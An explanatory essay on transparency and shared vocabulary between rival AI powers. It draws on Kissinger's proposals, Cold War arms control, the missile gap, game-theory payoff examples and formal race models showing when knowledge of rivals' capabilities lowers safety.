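# Shared vocabulary and mutual transparency between rival AI powers

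## What does it mean to say that AI talks must do more than limit an arms race?

In *The Age of AI* (2021), Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher called for shared vocabulary and mutual transparency between rival powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Kissinger was a former US Secretary of State who had worked on nuclear strategy since the 1950s, Schmidt had run Google, and Huttenlocher was dean of the computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argued that governments competing in AI should negotiate, and that the talks should go beyond "moderating an arms race" to "making sure that both sides know, in general terms, what the other is doing", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Countries and Companies Have No Idea What Each Other Are Working On*.

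Most weapons agreements set limits, such as a cap on missile launchers or a ban on tests in the atmosphere. The three authors wanted limits too, but they treated knowledge of the rival as a separate goal. They asked for four things: limits on the race, general knowledge of what the other side is doing, a dialogue that starts before a crisis, and a shared vocabulary. A government could agree to some of these and refuse the rest.

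### What the authors asked for

The authors wanted the major powers to "pursue their competition within a framework of verifiable limits", not to halt work on military AI. If the United States and its allies stopped by themselves, they warned in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, the result would be "a less balanced world" and no more peaceful. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, an essay on the book, Noema editor Nathan Gardels lists several of their proposals, none of which sets a numerical limit. Nuclear states would review their fail-safe systems to rule out cyberattacks on nuclear command or early warning. The leading AI powers would use diplomacy and the threat of force to keep the technology from anyone seeking it for "unacceptably destructive purposes". Rivals would agree on ways to allow more time for decisions in a crisis, and people would keep the final say over the use of advanced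 weapons.

The phrase "in general terms" sets the level of detail at which each side should know the other. The authors wanted AI powers to "identify the points of correspondence between their doctrines and those of rival powers", as Gardels quotes them, not to hand over designs. A doctrine is a state's stated principles for when and how it would use a military capability. For example, a doctrine could state whether a government would let software answer a cyberattack before any officer had looked at it, and a rival could learn this without learning how the software works. But at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), where he and Schmidt discussed the book, Kissinger pointed out that a government that warns an adversary of a danger may teach it something it had not yet developed.

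Schmidt told the same audience that he would like the AI conversation to come before a tragedy, unlike the nuclear doctrines, which Kissinger and his colleagues worked out only after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the first Soviet test. He was most worried about automatic systems that launch on warning, since an active cyberwar may leave people no time to decide. Kissinger also said, in a CBS interview reported by Fortune (2023), that AI acts so fast that it will cause trouble in a crisis. The book states, "If a crisis comes, it will be too late to begin discussing these issues." According to Kissinger, the United States and China had not even begun to do so as of December 2021.

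The authors call for a shared vocabulary because, they wrote, few eras have faced a challenge with so little agreement about its nature "or even the vocabulary necessary for discussing it". Gizmodo applies this to diplomacy, saying that the institutions that hold the most powerful AI lack the common words to open a dialogue. Suppose, for example, that two governments promise to report AI "incidents" to each other without defining the term. One counts any unexplained action by a model, while the other counts only actions that destroy something. The first sends forty reports in a year, receives none, and concludes that its partner is hiding things, although both have kept the promise as they understood it. Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book in Diplomatic Courier's *Humanity in the Age of AI*, thought it almost certain that Russia, China and the United States already understood the ethics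 of military AI differently. He also noted that the book said little about China's understanding of the technology.

### The terms of the argument

In an arms race, each side builds up mainly because it sees or fears that the other is building up. The standard example is the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, which at their heights held more than 60,000 weapons (Kissinger and Allison, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, 2023). Whether the term fits AI is debatable. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautioned in a Carnegie Council interview against applying the arms race and deterrence analogies to AI without examining them.

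A security dilemma can start an arms race between two states that both want only to be safe. When one state takes a step to protect itself, the other feels less safe and responds in kind. For example, a missile shield protects the country that builds it but weakens the other side's ability to strike back after an attack, so the other side builds more missiles to get through. In AI, the dilemma also discourages restraint. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* describes the United States and China as each worried that holding back would give the other an advantage.

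Governments have two main kinds of remedy, arms control and confidence-building measures. Arms control, in the usual narrow sense, means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons, such as the restrictions on missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Confidence-building measures are agreed practices that lower the risk of misjudgement without limiting weapons, such as giving notice of a military exercise so that a neighbour does not mistake it for an invasion, or keeping a hotline open. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* traces these measures to the Cold War, when rivals shared an interest in avoiding accidental war. For AI, it suggests dialogue, building norms and possibly agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems.

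Transparency and verification are easily confused. Transparency means giving a rival information about one's capabilities, plans or practices, whether or not the rival can check it. Washington and Moscow practised it when they told each other how they kept nuclear weapons from rogue actors at home. Verification means checking independently that a rival's statements are true or that it has kept its promises. Satellites that photograph missile silos do this, and the two governments agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance of their territory. A state can be transparent without being believed, or allow checks on one narrow matter, such as its number of launchers, while concealing nearly everything else.

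The last pair of terms comes from game theory. A fact is mutual knowledge when each side knows it. It is common knowledge when each side also knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows this in turn, and so on without end. Suppose American and Chinese engineers have each discovered that their own AI systems for spotting incoming missiles raise false alarms. Both governments know that such systems are unreliable, but neither knows that the other knows. In a tense week, each therefore has to allow for a commander on the other side who trusts the alarm. If an American spy then reports that the Chinese know about the false alarms, Washington will worry a little less, but Beijing still won't know what the Americans know. If the two governments tell each other in talks, and each believes the other has understood, neither has to guess what the other knows.

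Read strictly, the sentence in *The Age of AI* requires only that "both sides know", which good espionage could achieve. Talks can go further, but only if the words mean the same thing to both delegations, so the request for knowledge is tied to the request for a shared vocabulary.

### Why AI looked harder than nuclear weapons

Kissinger said at the Council on Foreign Relations that nuclear arms were "a much more transparent technology, which was large and could be counted". Enriching uranium takes a plant, and a missile needs a silo, a submarine or a vehicle. An AI capability is software, so a satellite can photograph the building that houses the computers but cannot show what they are training or what the finished model can do. Kissinger and Allison wrote that "Nuclear weapons are tangible; the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual." As a general rule, they concluded, constraints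 during the Cold War emerged where each side could feasibly verify what the other was doing.

Software also spreads. Huminski summarises the book's argument as the claim that AI is the first technology to be easy to develop and deploy, useful for both civilian and military purposes, and potentially very destructive. Because AI has both kinds of use, even an honest description of a model is hard to interpret. A model that finds flaws in code, for example, helps both the people who repair the code and those who attack it.

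Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but in 2023 Kissinger and Allison judged that AI scientists at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few smaller firms were far ahead of any comparable government effort. They also expected companies competing with one another to give too little weight to national interests. Cold War presidents who described the American arsenal were describing something their own government owned, but a president who wants to tell Beijing what the United States is doing in AI must first find out from the companies.

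The book raises a stranger difficulty with no close nuclear counterpart. It says that an AI that flies an aircraft or scans for targets may behave in ways an adversary cannot read, and that the adversary's usual signals and feints may not work on it. The weapon's owner may not understand it much better. Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* quotes the book as saying that a power wielding such a weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is". A government in that position could mislead a rival even when answering its questions in good faith.

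Arms control took decades to develop, but Kissinger and Allison also thought AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiation. They wanted restraints in place before states built AI into their security structures. Some later writers doubt that the old tools can be adapted at all. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across most kinds of mental work). It proposes other models, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

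### From the book to a proposal

Huminski noted that *The Age of AI* was better at raising questions than at answering them. Two years later, Kissinger and Allison offered something closer to an agenda. They began by setting aside Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and Gary Marcus's proposal for a global body to control it. They argued that all three repeated plans that had failed in the nuclear era because they required leading states to give up part of their sovereignty. As a precedent, they describe the American offer in 1946 to place atomic weapons under an international authority, which the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko rejected outright.

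Narrower efforts had worked, based on specific interests the superpowers shared even while each sought superiority. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other states, protect their own people from fallout, and avoid starting a war by mistake. In the article, "arms control" covers both the tacit and the written constraints that followed.

Kissinger and Allison saw only two AI superpowers, and therefore a short period in which two governments could settle the main guidelines between them. They urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to meet in private around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November 2023. The leaders would begin with three disclosures, none of which would limit an AI system. Each would tell the other how he personally assessed the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic applications, and how it made sure that its companies were not exporting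 risks. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round, modeled on Track II diplomacy, in which experts from each side meet without speaking for their governments. Formal negotiations and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency would come later.

### An older idea of arms control

The idea that enemies might cooperate on military matters without disarming was sixty years old by then, and Kissinger had been close to its origin. In the summer of 1960, a group of scholars met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to look for ways to control the nuclear competition. Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, and his younger colleague Morton Halperin summarized the results in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their definition, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints, starts from the observation that "our military relation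 with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides gain by avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of the competition, and limiting the violence if war breaks out anyway.

Schelling and Halperin treated cutting weapons as one possible means to those ends, but not the essential one. Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960) had already described measures against surprise attack that would make each side's retaliatory forces safer and less prone to accident, with no disarmament in the literal sense. His book with Halperin allowed for more weapons of some types as well as fewer, and for unspoken arrangements as well as negotiated ones. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), they also thought rivals should work together "to avoid false alarms and misunderstandings". A hotline counts as arms control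 by their definition, whereas in the narrow sense it is a confidence-building measure. They would have considered making sure that each side knows roughly what the other is doing an ordinary part of arms control.

Kissinger's own definition of arms control from those years emphasized instead an equilibrium between retaliatory forces. He thought a good control system should leave an aggressor less certain that an attack would succeed. This is compatible with what he asked for in 2021, because a state can tell its rival in outline what it is building and still leave the rival unsure of winning a war. But the two aims conflict when the details of a weapon determine whether an attack on it would work.

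The same tension is sharper in Schelling's writings. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) compares *Strategy and Arms Control* with Schelling's other work from the period. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Schelling advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim mainly to raise the level of risk for the Soviet leadership, and only secondarily to destroy targets. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) recommend exploiting uncertainty to coerce an opponent. A government that follows this advice has a reason to keep its rival uninformed. Gavin finds that Schelling's ideas about both arms control and coercion shaped American policy, the former through the arms treaties of the 1970s and the latter through the bombing of North Vietnam.

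## How does not knowing what a rival is building drive a race?

A government that keeps its rival guessing, as Schelling recommended for coercion, may make the rival more careful, but it may also lead the rival to build more weapons. Suppose a state hides its weapons research, perhaps only to conceal how weak it is. The rival's planners must estimate what they cannot see, and they lean towards high figures because an overestimate wastes money while an underestimate could lose a war. The rival then builds enough to match the estimate. The first state sees the new weapons but not the mistaken estimate behind them, so its planners prepare for the worst explanation, that the rival means to attack. Each side now has real evidence that the other is arming, even if neither wanted to arm at the start.

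### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race for a powerful new AI system or to hold back. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's mirror them.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

Both rivals do best if they both hold back, since they save money and avoid the accidents that come with haste. Racing while the other holds back brings an advantage, but the costs and dangers make it slightly worse than shared restraint. The worst outcome for either side is to hold back while the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either may leave to chase a hare.

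A's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B racing. Holding back is worth 4(1 − p) + 0p, or 4 − 4p. Racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Racing is better when 3 − p is greater than 4 − 4p, which is when p is above 1/3.

Suppose both states start with p at 1/4. Holding back is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so both hold back and each gets 4. Then B's laboratories stop publishing their results. A's analysts cannot tell whether B has started a secret project or is embarrassed by its failures, so they raise p to 1/2. Racing is now worth 2.5 to A and holding back only 2, so A races. B sees this and races too, and each ends up with 2, even though neither state's preferences have changed.

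B could have prevented this by showing A that B's laboratories were idle. Just saying so would have done less, because B wants A to hold back regardless of what B is planning, and a state with a secret project would say the same thing. The information has to be credible, which usually means that A can check some of it or that B would lose something by lying.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore best for A whatever it believes B will do. Information alone no longer helps, because A would race even with proof that B will hold back. To stop this race, the two states would have to change the payoffs, for instance with an agreement that makes cheating easy to detect and less rewarding.

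Fear of losing has a similar but weaker effect. Put the payoff for racing alone back at 3, but suppose that a state that holds back alone loses its independence and gets −10 instead of 0. A should then race once p passes 1/13, or about 8 percent. Information could still stop the race, but it would have to make A almost certain of B's restraint, and few intelligence services can offer that. (In some formal models better information makes a race more dangerous, but they start from different assumptions.)

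### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. American planners feared that a large Soviet missile force could destroy most of their bombers on the ground. Haydn Belfield's essay on mistaken races, *Are you really in a race?*, dates the peak of the alarm to the summer of 1958, when the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961.

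The official forecast of February 1960, the U.S. Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, was lower but still alarming. The board, made up of the American intelligence agencies, expected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief expected 640 by mid-1963 and disagreed with the other members' conclusion that there was no sign of a crash programme. The board based its figures partly on how many missiles it calculated Soviet planners would need for various kinds of attack, so they depended partly on its members' assumptions about what those planners wanted.

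Six months later, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were producing ICBMs. They had not positively identified any operational launch site outside the known test range. They sketched three possible programmes, which would give the Soviets 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy preferred the lowest figure, the director of the CIA the middle one, and the Air Force the highest. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence came from searches that had found nothing, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His Air Force counterpart wanted to project the highest rate of growth through 1965, "lacking contradictory information".

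The contradictory information arrived within a year. American satellites began returning photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960, and in September 1961 the agencies issued *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Censors have blacked out how the agencies obtained the new evidence, but the surviving text refers to much better coverage of suspected sites since mid-1960. The table compares this figure with the earlier forecasts, including those of the separate agencies, which a CIA official summarised in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

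| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| U.S. Intelligence Board, February 1960 | 140–200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Agencies together, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force, dissenting, September 1961 | about 50 |

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, later put the Soviet total at four missiles, compared with about forty American ones. Belfield uses Ellsberg's figure of four, which is well below the range in the official estimate.

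The agencies concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and work on a better design. Nikita Khrushchev, meanwhile, boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The boast alarmed the people he hoped to intimidate, and secrecy made it hard to disprove. Belfield thinks the scare brought the American build-up forward by around five years. This is a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and the United States was already testing its own ICBMs in June 1957, before the first Soviet success.

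Better information corrected the estimate but did not end the competition. The agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. During the rest of the 1960s, according to the CIA's *Part II Soviet Strategic Force Development from Intentions and Capabilities*, American forecasters underestimated the Soviet build-up instead, failing to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers. This sequence fits the spiral, in which one side arms against an imagined build-up and its rival then arms in response, though Moscow also had its own reasons for wanting more missiles.

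### The race against a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. German chemists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and the refugee physicists around Szilárd believed they were racing Hitler. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP.

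Germany gave up on building an atomic bomb in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago, so the Allies spent the next three years racing a rival that had already stopped. Belfield lists three reasons for Germany's decision. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other arms production needed the materials and workers. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the project, could not rule out that a fission explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

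Unlike the missile gap, this was not a spiral, since Germany was not responding to an American programme. It is also weaker evidence that information can stop a race. By the end of 1944, people at Los Alamos knew that the German project was dead. The physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave, but almost none of his colleagues followed him. The United States had started the work out of fear of Germany, but by then it had other reasons to finish, and for a country at war the payoff for having the bomb alone was probably closer to the 5 in the example than to the 3.

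Belfield chose these cases as warnings, and he mentions mistakes in the other direction too, such as the American belief that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb, when they needed only four years. He also describes a race that continued even though the truth was public. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat, and after signing the 1972 convention against such weapons they carried out the largest biological weapons programme in history.

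### Is there an AI arms race?

Paul Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "there is no AI arms race." He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more comparable states to increase military spending abnormally fast, at the same time and because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25. Bloomberg Government had found $5 billion of AI research in the American defence budget for 2020, about 0.7 percent of the total. Scharre added that AI is not a weapon. He compared it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and pointed out that most of the money for AI came from private firms that were not building arms.

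The argument relies on AI's share of the budget, which doesn't show how fast AI spending is growing, but it still holds. At 0.7 percent, the Pentagon could have doubled its AI spending and added less than one percent to its whole budget. Private spending is harder to set aside in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson assumes that four American companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. Very little of that will buy weapons, so by Wallace's test it still isn't an arms race. But that test counts only defence budgets, so it leaves out the models that companies sell to the public, which can also find flaws in another country's software.

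Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", and his main example was speed. He quoted Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions and the machines were faster, "even if they're bad". A state that does not know how much its rival has automated has to guess, and a wrong guess could push both towards a war too fast for people to control.

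He also warned that believing in a race can do harm even if there is none, because militaries in a hurry cut back on testing. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows how haste can reduce testing, but the pressure came from a funding deadline, so it does not show that fear of China would have the same effect.

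If an arms race depends on motive and not on spending, the question is whether each side is building because of the other. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, thinks China is not. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the American story of a race for global dominance largely "a fiction", and adds, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He and the researcher Kristy Loke have also argued that the contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is between American companies, and that these companies use the prospect of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear of Chinese AI to 2017, when China's State Council announced a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

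### What China says it wants

Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. The advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target. Their stated aim is to spread AI through the economy so that China depends less on low-cost exports, and the government's AI+ Initiative encourages firms to adopt it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. A year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agreed in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, but they feared that the United States could provoke it into racing.

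A secret project would leave no trace in policy papers, as an American official could point out. The same was true of Soviet missiles in 1960, yet the Army's analysts were right to give weight to a search that had found nothing. A missile site is easier to photograph than a decision to train a larger model, so the parallel is imperfect. But a project on the scale of the American companies' efforts would need chips, power stations and engineers in quantities that are hard to hide.

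Ferguson sees two races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and thinks Beijing has good reason to be afraid. The Trump administration's declared strategy is "to achieve global AI dominance". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a plan for an "AI-first warfighting force". Early in the American and Israeli war against Iran, newspapers credited AI with much of the targeting. Ferguson thinks these reports almost certainly both exaggerated AI's importance and frightened America's adversaries. Chinese planners who read them face the same problem American planners faced when Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and would be prudent to assume the reports are true. Ferguson's evidence is about why China might race, so it does not contradict the finding that China had not made AGI its goal.

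### What winning would be worth

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley think the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage. They reason that AI systems able to do AI research would help design better systems, which would do still better research. A lead of a few months could then grow until the other side could not catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those who want democratic countries to get there first. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Politicians in both parties hold a looser version of this view. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz on beating China "in the AI race" and the Democrat Chuck Schumer on the danger of falling behind "everywhere".

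If this is right, racing alone is worth 5 or more, and reassuring news about Chinese intentions would not slow the United States. Opponents dispute how much the winner would gain. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligent system would struggle to disarm a nuclear power that took countermeasures. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it could be decisive. Rendall and his colleagues are most concerned that the winner might lose control of what it had built. In that case, racing alone could be worth less than shared restraint, perhaps less than anything else in the table, and the prisoner's dilemma would turn back into a stag hunt.

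The two governments may assign different payoffs to racing alone. Suppose Washington puts the payoff at 5 and Beijing puts it at 3. Washington races whatever it believes about China. Beijing would rather hold back, but once it understands Washington's payoff, it expects Washington to race and races too. China could not prevent this by disclosing its plans. Evidence that advanced AI is hard to control might prevent it, because it would lower the value Washington places on winning.

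### How far ahead is the United States?

An estimate of the gap between rivals can support almost any policy, because there are many ways to measure it. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* lists research spending, manufacturing, business adoption and the number of military systems that use AI, none of which measures how good the models are. It finds that the results are mixed but favour the United States, whose private sector employs twice as many AI researchers.

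The best-known figures of 2026 come from Anthropic, an American AI company, and Ferguson reports them. They measure different things:

- **Six to 18 months** is Anthropic's forecast of how long others would need to match Mythos, a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in a widely trusted operating system. It covers open-source developers and foreign programmes in general, and concerns one model.
- **12 to 24 months** is the lead that Anthropic wants American policy to secure by 2028. It is a goal.
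- **Eleven times** is the advantage in compute, the computing power for training and running AI, that Anthropic expects the United States to have over China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions on chips. It measures the means of building models and depends on a policy.

None of these figures comes from testing Chinese and American models on the same tasks. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and supports the export controls that its figures help to justify. The Air Force was in a similar position when it gave the highest estimates of Russia's ICBMs, since it would operate America's. Direct tests would be better evidence, but outsiders can test only the models they can get. Anthropic first offered Mythos to just over fifty organisations rather than to the public, and a Chinese company could withhold its best model in the same way.

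Neither government would know what to do even if it had an exact figure for the gap. A gap of six months is trivial if AI advances steadily and rivals can copy one another, but it could be decisive if the leading system starts to improve itself. A company published the goal of 12 to 24 months, and Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether the American government shares it. If they assume it does, they have grounds to put the probability of the United States racing well above one in three.

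## Can knowing more about a rival make a race more dangerous?

In the payoff example, B could have stopped the race by proving that its laboratories were idle. But if the laboratories had been busy and only a few weeks behind A's, the same openness would have given A a reason to hurry, and a state that hurries with a dangerous technology is likely to skip tests.

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between AI teams. They found, to their surprise, that the more the teams know about one another's capabilities, and about their own, the greater the danger of a disaster. If this holds for governments, letting each side know roughly what the other is doing, as *The Age of AI* recommends, could do harm.

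### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, x, a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

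| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| Another team wins and that team's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so skill matters more when µ is larger. Giving up all safety adds only 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, a careless team will therefore rarely overtake a better one, but if µ is 0.5, the winner depends almost entirely on how much safety each team gives up.

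Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice, under three states of knowledge. One example has two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

Suppose first that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises that chance by about 0.1/2, or 5 percentage points. Winning is worth nearly 1 more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.05. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 10 percent risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. It therefore gains nothing by reducing safety, and both teams choose complete safety. For n teams, the general formula is s = µ/(en), capped at 1.

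If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), which here is x/2. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team has little chance unless it takes risks.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can base its safety level on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader sets its safety at s, the second team must set its own at s − Δ to draw level. The second team's payoff would then be s − Δ if it won and (1 − e)s if it let the leader win, where e is the fraction of the payoff a team loses when its rival wins instead. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to challenge it.

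When teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 race without knowing either capability, the better team wins and its AI is safe. When each team knows only its own capability, the better team chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. When both teams know both capabilities, the better team sees that its lead is only 0.2 and cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the risk to 80 percent.

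A wider gap reverses the last step. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, the leader chooses 0.9 if it knows only its own strength, a 10 percent risk. If it also knows how weak its rival is, it chooses complete safety. The overall risk is an average across all the pairs of capabilities that could occur. The paper's formulas give these values:

| Teams | e | µ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
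|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

For diplomacy, the last two columns matter most, because a government will know its own capability whatever it agrees to. (In 2013 Armstrong and his colleagues thought that AI teams were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.) With two bitter rivals, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, and the difference grows as skill becomes more important. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. Once both capabilities are public, the winner can be dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability, which is more likely than both being weak.

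The third row is an exception, because sharing information reduces the risk from 56 to 42 percent when enmity is moderate and skill matters little. The last row resembles a race among companies more than one between two governments. Knowing about the others makes almost no difference there, because competition among five rivals has already driven safety down.

The harm from openness follows from several assumptions. The team with the highest score wins for certain, so even a tiny lead is worth defending at great risk. Each unit of safety a team gives up adds exactly one unit of speed. Information is exact, and nobody can bluff. The teams cannot leave the race or make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that coordination might let teams avoid the equilibrium, and they warned that secrecy can hinder the trust this would need.

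### When luck matters

A team with a small lead does not always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model but allowed for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62 percent of the time when m is 1 and 95 percent of the time when m is 6. In the limit of infinite m, the state with the higher score always wins, and the model becomes that of Armstrong and his colleagues.

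A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, whatever the states know. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge of both capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. The harm at these settings need not be large. In the limit where luck plays no part, the earlier model's formulas give a risk of about 49 percent with either kind of knowledge.

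The two papers differ because luck changes how much a state can gain by cutting safety. Suppose two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1. If m is 10, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 percent. If m is 2, so that luck matters more, its chance rises only to 55 percent, which hardly justifies the extra risk of disaster. Close rivals then have much less reason to drive each other's safety down. Openness still helps when one state is far ahead, because neither state has a reason to take risks for speed if it knows how large the gap is.

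Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and was spending heavily and keeping its results secret. On this account, governments should exchange information about capabilities early on, and do so more cautiously near the end.

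It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. Developers often improve a frontier model by training a larger version of something they already know how to build, which suggests high decisiveness. But nobody has shown which methods lead to superintelligence, so luck could still matter. States also act on their beliefs about decisiveness. An official who thinks a lead of a few months will settle the contest for good believes the race is highly decisive, and would be the most likely to respond badly to news that China is close behind.

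The paper gives four historical examples. Public knowledge of a wide gap helps explain why most states accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not try to catch up with the nuclear powers. Sputnik made a narrow gap public, and the United States, which had not been in a hurry, launched a satellite four months later. South Africa hid its bomb programme and set off no race with its neighbours. Moscow might have prevented the American build-up during the missile gap by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

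These cases fit the model loosely at best. Unlike the Americans during the missile gap, the states in the model have no false estimates. Sputnik sped up the American programme, but the paper does not show that it led the United States to take greater risks with safety, and it concedes that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other races. The cases make the mechanisms plausible, but they cannot show the level of decisiveness at which openness becomes harmful.

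The paper also considers a race in which either the winner's or the loser's experiments can cause a disaster. This makes both sides less careful, because each controls only part of the risk and gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. AI developers test powerful systems long before anyone has won, so this version is probably closer to their situation.

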